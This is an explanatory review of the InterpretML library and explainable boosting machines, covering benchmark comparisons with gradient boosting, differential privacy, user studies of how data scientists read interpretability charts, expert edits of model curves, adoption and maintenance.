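Two studies from 2026 report better results for the EBM. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, July 2026) compared six models on 40 datasets by AUROC. The EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, followed by LightGBM with 2.80 and XGBoost with 3.20. Krishnamoorthy had no reason to favor the EBM, since it beat the new method that the study introduced.

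The EBM and LightGBM are effectively tied, with the EBM winning on 20 datasets and losing on 19. The EBM's small lead comes from one artificial dataset, without which LightGBM would have both the better average rank and the higher average AUROC. Krishnamoorthy generated 16 of the 40 datasets to test how well models handle particular structures, especially interactions. The one behind the EBM's lead has two pairwise interactions hidden among 100 features, and on it the EBM scored 0.956 while LightGBM came last with 0.870. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with an average of 0.909 against 0.908.

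Krishnamoorthy also did much less tuning than Erickson and colleagues, trying eight combinations of settings for LightGBM and four for the EBM. LightGBM could use at most 200 trees. In TabArena, tuning helps LightGBM much more than the EBM, so limited tuning probably favours the EBM.

Dataset size also seems to matter. Among the real datasets, the EBM scored higher than LightGBM on seven of the eight with at most 1,000 rows, including heart disease (0.895 against 0.879) and a set of 155 hepatitis patients (0.843 against 0.781). On the 16 larger datasets, LightGBM scored higher on ten and the EBM on three. This is likely because the EBM's restricted form helps it avoid fitting noise when data are scarce, but limits it when there are enough rows to learn more complicated patterns.

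Krishnamoorthy also measured complexity by counting the fitted parts a reviewer would have to inspect. The average was 3,273 table cells for the EBM, 3,415 tree leaves for LightGBM and 1,708 leaves for XGBoost. RuleFit, which builds a linear model from if-then rules, had 131 parts, and its average AUROC was only 0.007 below the EBM's.

This count is a poor guide to how readable an EBM is. A person can read 60 neighbouring cells at a glance because they form one curve, but 60 leaves from different trees have no such order. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the parts are not equivalent. The comparison with RuleFit is still a fair challenge to the EBM, because someone who must approve every part of a model may prefer 131 rules to dozens of detailed charts.

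The other study, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026), ranked six models on regression datasets from PMLB, a public collection. An earlier version of TabPFN came first with an average rank of 1.63, followed by the EBM with 2.26 and XGBoost with 3.30. Caruana co-wrote the study.

Jia and colleagues chose the interaction terms for the EBM in this comparison with a method they call TabDistill. They trained TabPFN on the data, used an explanation method to find the combinations of features that most often affected its predictions, and gave the EBM the top four as its interaction terms. A combination can include three features, which is too many for an ordinary heat map. In a separate test of nine ways to choose the terms, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 on regression, compared with 4.64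 for FAST, InterpretML's usual method. This suggests that better interaction terms could make EBMs more accurate.

The datasets also suited the EBM. All had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, so there were at most 36 pairs of features to choose from. Some may have been artificial, since Erickson and colleagues found that PMLB contains many versions of datasets made from mathematical formulas. TabArena leaves such datasets out.

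The studies therefore conflict less than their rankings suggest. An EBM is a strong choice for a table with up to about a thousand rows, or for someone who will not spend time on tuning. With tens of thousands of rows and thorough tuning, gradient boosting will usually be more accurate, though often not by much.

### Accuracy under differential privacy

Privacy can cost further accuracy. An EBM shows what it learned bin by bin, and a bin with very few people in it could reveal something about them. InterpretML therefore includes a version with differential privacy, which Nori, Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2021. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's row, and any set $S$ of possible models, a private training method $M$ must satisfy

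$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The example on InterpretML's repository page uses $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. Since $e^1$ is about 2.7, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result to at most about 2.7 times what it would be otherwise, plus 0.00001.

To give such a guarantee, training has to add random noise to what it computes from people's rows. In an EBM, the noise is added mainly to the average error in each leaf of the tiny trees. Noise large enough to hide one person hardly changes the average for 10,000 people, but it can swamp the average for ten. The loss of accuracy should therefore be worst for small datasets and rare groups. More rounds of training also require more noise in each round, because every use of the data reveals a little more.

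The scores in the project's tables are for ordinary EBMs, and differentially private EBMs will probably score lower. The private version uses the same commands, so it is easy to train both and measure how much accuracy is lost at the required $\varepsilon$.

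## How people use InterpretML and what they understand

A slightly less accurate model can be worth accepting because people can check it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists do check such models in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which won an honorable mention at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Three of InterpretML's four creators, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, co-wrote the paper.

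They first interviewed six data scientists about what goes wrong in their daily work and identified six common problems. They then built these problems into the Adult Income data, or into questions about it, and recruited 11 data scientists through a technology company's mailing list. Each participant received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one tool. Six used a GAM from InterpretML, with one curve per feature. The other five used the SHAP Python package to explain a LightGBM model.

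| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---:|
| Badly filled gaps | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Replaced weekly working hours with broad bands | 3 of 11 |
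| Old data | Asked whether a model of 1994 incomes would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Most of the problems they noticed were the last two, which call for general caution more than for reading a curve. The first four are flaws in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

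The altered ages produced a spike at 38 in the chart for age. One participant using the GAM noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation accurately showed that the model gave 38-year-olds a higher chance of a high income, but the data behind it were wrong. A participant using SHAP also ran a statistical test on age, which agreed with the chart, and concluded "All's good!" The test used the same altered data, so it could not have exposed the problem.

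Reputation also influenced people. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But two others made little use of their tools, because they had expected an explanation in words or couldn't tell how the software calculated its numbers.

### The survey

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They preregistered the survey, announcing which results they would compare before analysing any. Each participant saw charts from one of the two tools. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the global and local explanations so that the least important features appeared most important.

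People who saw the GAM's charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than those who saw SHAP's. They also felt more confident and reported less mental effort. Both groups had less confidence in the model when its explanations were nonsense, and the GAM group doubted it more. This is good evidence that people find a GAM's charts easier to read than SHAP's.

It did not make them more cautious about using the model. Of all participants, 18.3% rated its readiness to deploy as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds considered it ready. The ratings did not differ significantly between real and rearranged explanations. One person looking at rearranged SHAP charts made up a story about a married, college-educated person with a full-time job, and decided that the prediction "makes actual sense". Another person looking at rearranged GAM charts asked, "what the heck is happening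 with the 37/38 year olds?"

Few participants knew what the numbers on the charts meant. When the researchers asked them to describe the score axis, which is in log-odds, only 5.6% described it accurately for local explanations and 1.9% for the charts of single features. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. So a person can pick out the third-longest bar without knowing what its length measures.

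People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts slightly more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, though this link was weak (a correlation of −0.27, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Survey participants who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), a stronger link than the first study suggests. The researchers had not preregistered these analyses.

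The study had no group that saw the model without an explanation, so it can't show that the charts made people too trusting. Two thirds might have approved the model anyway. The deployment question was also hypothetical, and the participants saw fixed images they could not explore. The researchers recruited partly inside one company, although they also advertised on social media.

The comparison between the tools has a different weakness, because the two groups looked at different models. The researchers wanted to apply SHAP to the GAM, but the computation would have taken too long. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), so the difference between them probably matters less than the design of the charts. One participant complained that reading SHAP's local chart would take calipers. InterpretML draws its own charts of SHAP values, so the result may not apply to them.

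Three of the researchers had built one of the tools, and that tool did better. But they also published results that reflect badly on it, and preregistration left them less room to choose favourable comparisons. They mainly recommended designing tools that slow people down, for example by letting them ask follow-up questions or compare several explanations.

### Experts who edit the curves

Most of the 11 data scientists in the first study did not know the Adult Income data. People who know a subject well can do more with a readable model, including change it. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper by Nori, Caruana, Wang, Kale and others, discusses editing models to reflect human knowledge and values. The website ecosyste.ms lists GAM Changer, a visual editor for EBMs. In August 2023, InterpretML added commands to remove features or terms from a trained EBM and to scale terms.

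In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM to predict lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes wet ground behave like a liquid and slide sideways, often towards a river. They used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, of which 3,055 had spread. The model had five features and ten terms for pairs of features.

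Two of the patterns contradicted physics. Groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted risk, although shallow groundwater should raise it because more of the soil is wet. The heat map for groundwater and shaking also showed low risk where the groundwater was shallow and the shaking was strong. Hsiao and colleagues traced both patterns to a shortage of data. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and two of them had spread. A factor missing from the model's data, such as soil type, may have protected the others.

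They corrected the curves for groundwater and shaking by choosing the points that made physical sense and fitting an S-shaped curve to them:

$$f(x)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}+d$$

The numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ set the curve's steepness, position, height and starting level. The curve cannot change direction, and it levels off at both ends, so extreme values do not have extreme effects. This shape fitted distance to the river badly, so they drew a single step by hand. They then added pairs of corrected curves to make new heat maps, scaled these to the range of the old ones, and replaced the cells that differed by more than 40% of that range. This changed about 12% of the 900 cells for groundwater and shaking.

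The corrected model did worse on the test sites. Its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80, while XGBoost had scored 0.92 on the same data. The changes fixed 56 wrong predictions but introduced 109 new ones, most of them false alarms. Hsiao and colleagues call a 4–5% loss of accuracy acceptable, but AUROC fell by more than that.

One site was 90 metres from the river and had strong shaking. The original model correctly predicted no spreading there, mainly because a pair term greatly lowered the predicted risk for strong shaking near a river, contributing −3.7 in log-odds. After the correction, the same term contributed +3.2 and the model wrongly predicted spreading. The researchers prefer the corrected model because the relationships it uses are physically sound.

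The researchers could still be right despite the lower score on the same earthquake. Removing the asthma effect from the pneumonia model would probably also have lowered its score on past patients, while making it safer to use. But the reason for the asthma correction was known, whereas the reason for this one is a guess about the soil. The researchers did not test the corrected model on a different earthquake, which would be the best way to check whether it is better.

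SHAP revealed the same unphysical effect of shaking in XGBoost and in a random forest, so a black-box explainer was enough to find that problem. But only the EBM, a glass-box model, let the researchers correct it directly. Even so, they did not edit the EBM's most important term, a heat map for elevation and shaking, because they had no physical theory of what it should look like.

Experts faced a similar trade-off when they corrected a controller for an offshore wind farm. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026), a neural network learned by trial and error when the farm should produce less power than planned to help balance the Belgian grid. The researchers then trained an EBM to imitate it. In simulations based on historical data, the network cut the farm's costs from mismatches between planned and actual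 power by 93%, and the full EBM cut them by 89%.

But one of the EBM's curves made the farm keep deviating from its plan in the same direction, even if the deviation was only a forecasting error. The researchers replaced this curve with a pair term and kept only effects that an expert could justify to the grid operator. This reduced the saving to 80%, and giving more weight to the most valuable decisions in training raised it to 82%. A simple price rule of the kind often used in the industry saved 54%. Bruninx and colleagues have not yet used the controller on a real wind farm.

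### Language models as readers

In 2023 Nori and other researchers gave the curves to language models and published the results in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. An EBM suits this because each feature's curve is a table of numbers that can be written out as text, so a language model can examine one feature at a time. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* followed, and ecosyste.ms lists both papers.

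The language models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The idea could still help with the problem Kaur and colleagues found, because a language model could point out the spike at 38 to someone who would otherwise accept it. But that person might also accept the language model's explanation without checking it.

### Adoption

InterpretML's creators opened its code repository on May 3, 2019. The *interpret-core* page on piwheels, a site that prepares Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, lists 50 releases, from version 0.1.16 on September 18, 2019 to 0.7.8 on March 17, 2026. The longest gap between releases was 14 months, from September 2021 to November 2022.

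GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. InterpretML had 5,831 stars in December 2023 and 6,664 on September 5, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Downloads have probably grown faster. The core package had 274,213 downloads a month in about spring 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*, and by about September 2025 all the project's Python packages together had 703,267.

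These two figures are not directly comparable, because the second probably counts some installations twice. `interpret` is a tiny package that depends on `interpret-core`, so installing `interpret` normally downloads both. Download counts are unreliable in any case. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that caching lowers them, scripts can inflate them, and mirror sites can do either. It adds that a high count doesn't mean a project is good. Download counts also don't show whether the people who installed InterpretML trained an EBM, ran SHAP or opened a chart.

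Published research is better evidence of real use. The developers list more than 100 papers that use EBMs or compare them with other models, on subjects including concrete strength, Alzheimer's disease, football and distant galaxies. The list shows how widely researchers have tried the method, but not how often it changed a decision.

In finance, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, combined the two kinds of explanation that InterpretML offers. They trained XGBoost on loan data, used SHAP to rank the features, and trained an EBM on the top ten, which removed 88.5% of the features. They report that the EBM performed comparably to the full XGBoost model. This is a practical way to address Greenwell's complaint that an EBM with hundreds of terms is hard to read. They used SHAP only to select features, so a poor ranking might make the EBM less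 accurate, but its explanations would still be exact.

For very large datasets, the developers point users to SynapseML, a Microsoft tool that can spread EBM training over many computers on the Azure cloud. They say InterpretML itself can train on 100 million rows in several hours.

Support for R, a language popular with statisticians, is much more limited. The official R package, which Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026) document in *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, has three functions, which train a classifier, predict probabilities and draw one feature's curve, so it can't predict quantities such as prices. CRAN, the main R archive, removed an earlier version and published the current one on March 3, 2026. Greenwell's ebm package, released a week later, instead runs the Python software from R through a connecting package, which R-universe's *ebm 0.1.0* lists as a dependency.

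### Upkeep

InterpretML depends heavily on one person, Paul Koch, and could slow down quickly if he left. In the contributor record on ecosyste.ms, Koch has made 1,982 changes to the code and a shared project account 1,325, while nobody else has made more than 45. Koch and the other maintainers have been responsive, closing problem reports in an average of 16 days in the latest year on record, compared with six months over the project's whole life.

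InterpretML also relies on other people's packages, a second risk that became clear in version 0.6.0, in March 2024. The developers removed the decision rule list from the documentation because the package behind it, skope-rules, no longer seemed to have an active maintainer. Newcomers can still find the rule list among the supported models on the repository page. In the same release, the developers had to adapt their code because the SHAP package had changed the format of its results.

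An automated security check in August 2025 gave the repository 3.3 out of 10. It found 32 known vulnerabilities and that a second person had approved only one of 28 recent changes, but it gave full marks for active maintenance. In March 2026 the developers reduced their use of outside software by dropping four Python packages and rewriting some of the chart software without React, a popular JavaScript library, according to NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026).

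### Other tools

Someone who already has a boosted-tree model and only wants to explain it may not need InterpretML. The SHAP package has a fast method for explaining tree models and can chart both local and global explanations. InterpretML is more useful to someone still choosing a model, because it can train an interpretable one and show its explanations beside those of a black-box model.

IBM's AI Explainability 360, also from 2019, covers more kinds of explanation than InterpretML. Some of its methods explain a prediction by showing similar cases, which may suit a loan officer or a customer better than a curve in log-odds.

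PiML is closer to InterpretML and includes the EBM as one of nine readable models. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, who describe it in *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023), designed it with banks in mind, since they routinely have to validate their models. Its main addition is a set of tests that look for groups of cases where the model does badly, measure how much small changes in the data affect it, and check whether it treats groups of people differently. Some participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues wanted more tests like these before they would deploy the model. A bank could run these tests on an EBM and still read its curves, but it would have to train the EBM inside PiML, because PiML treats any imported model as a black box.

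Other tools can analyze the internal parts of neural networks. Captum, for example, can estimate how much individual layers or neurons contribute to a prediction in networks built with the PyTorch software. InterpretML cannot do this because its black-box explainers use only a network's inputs and outputs.
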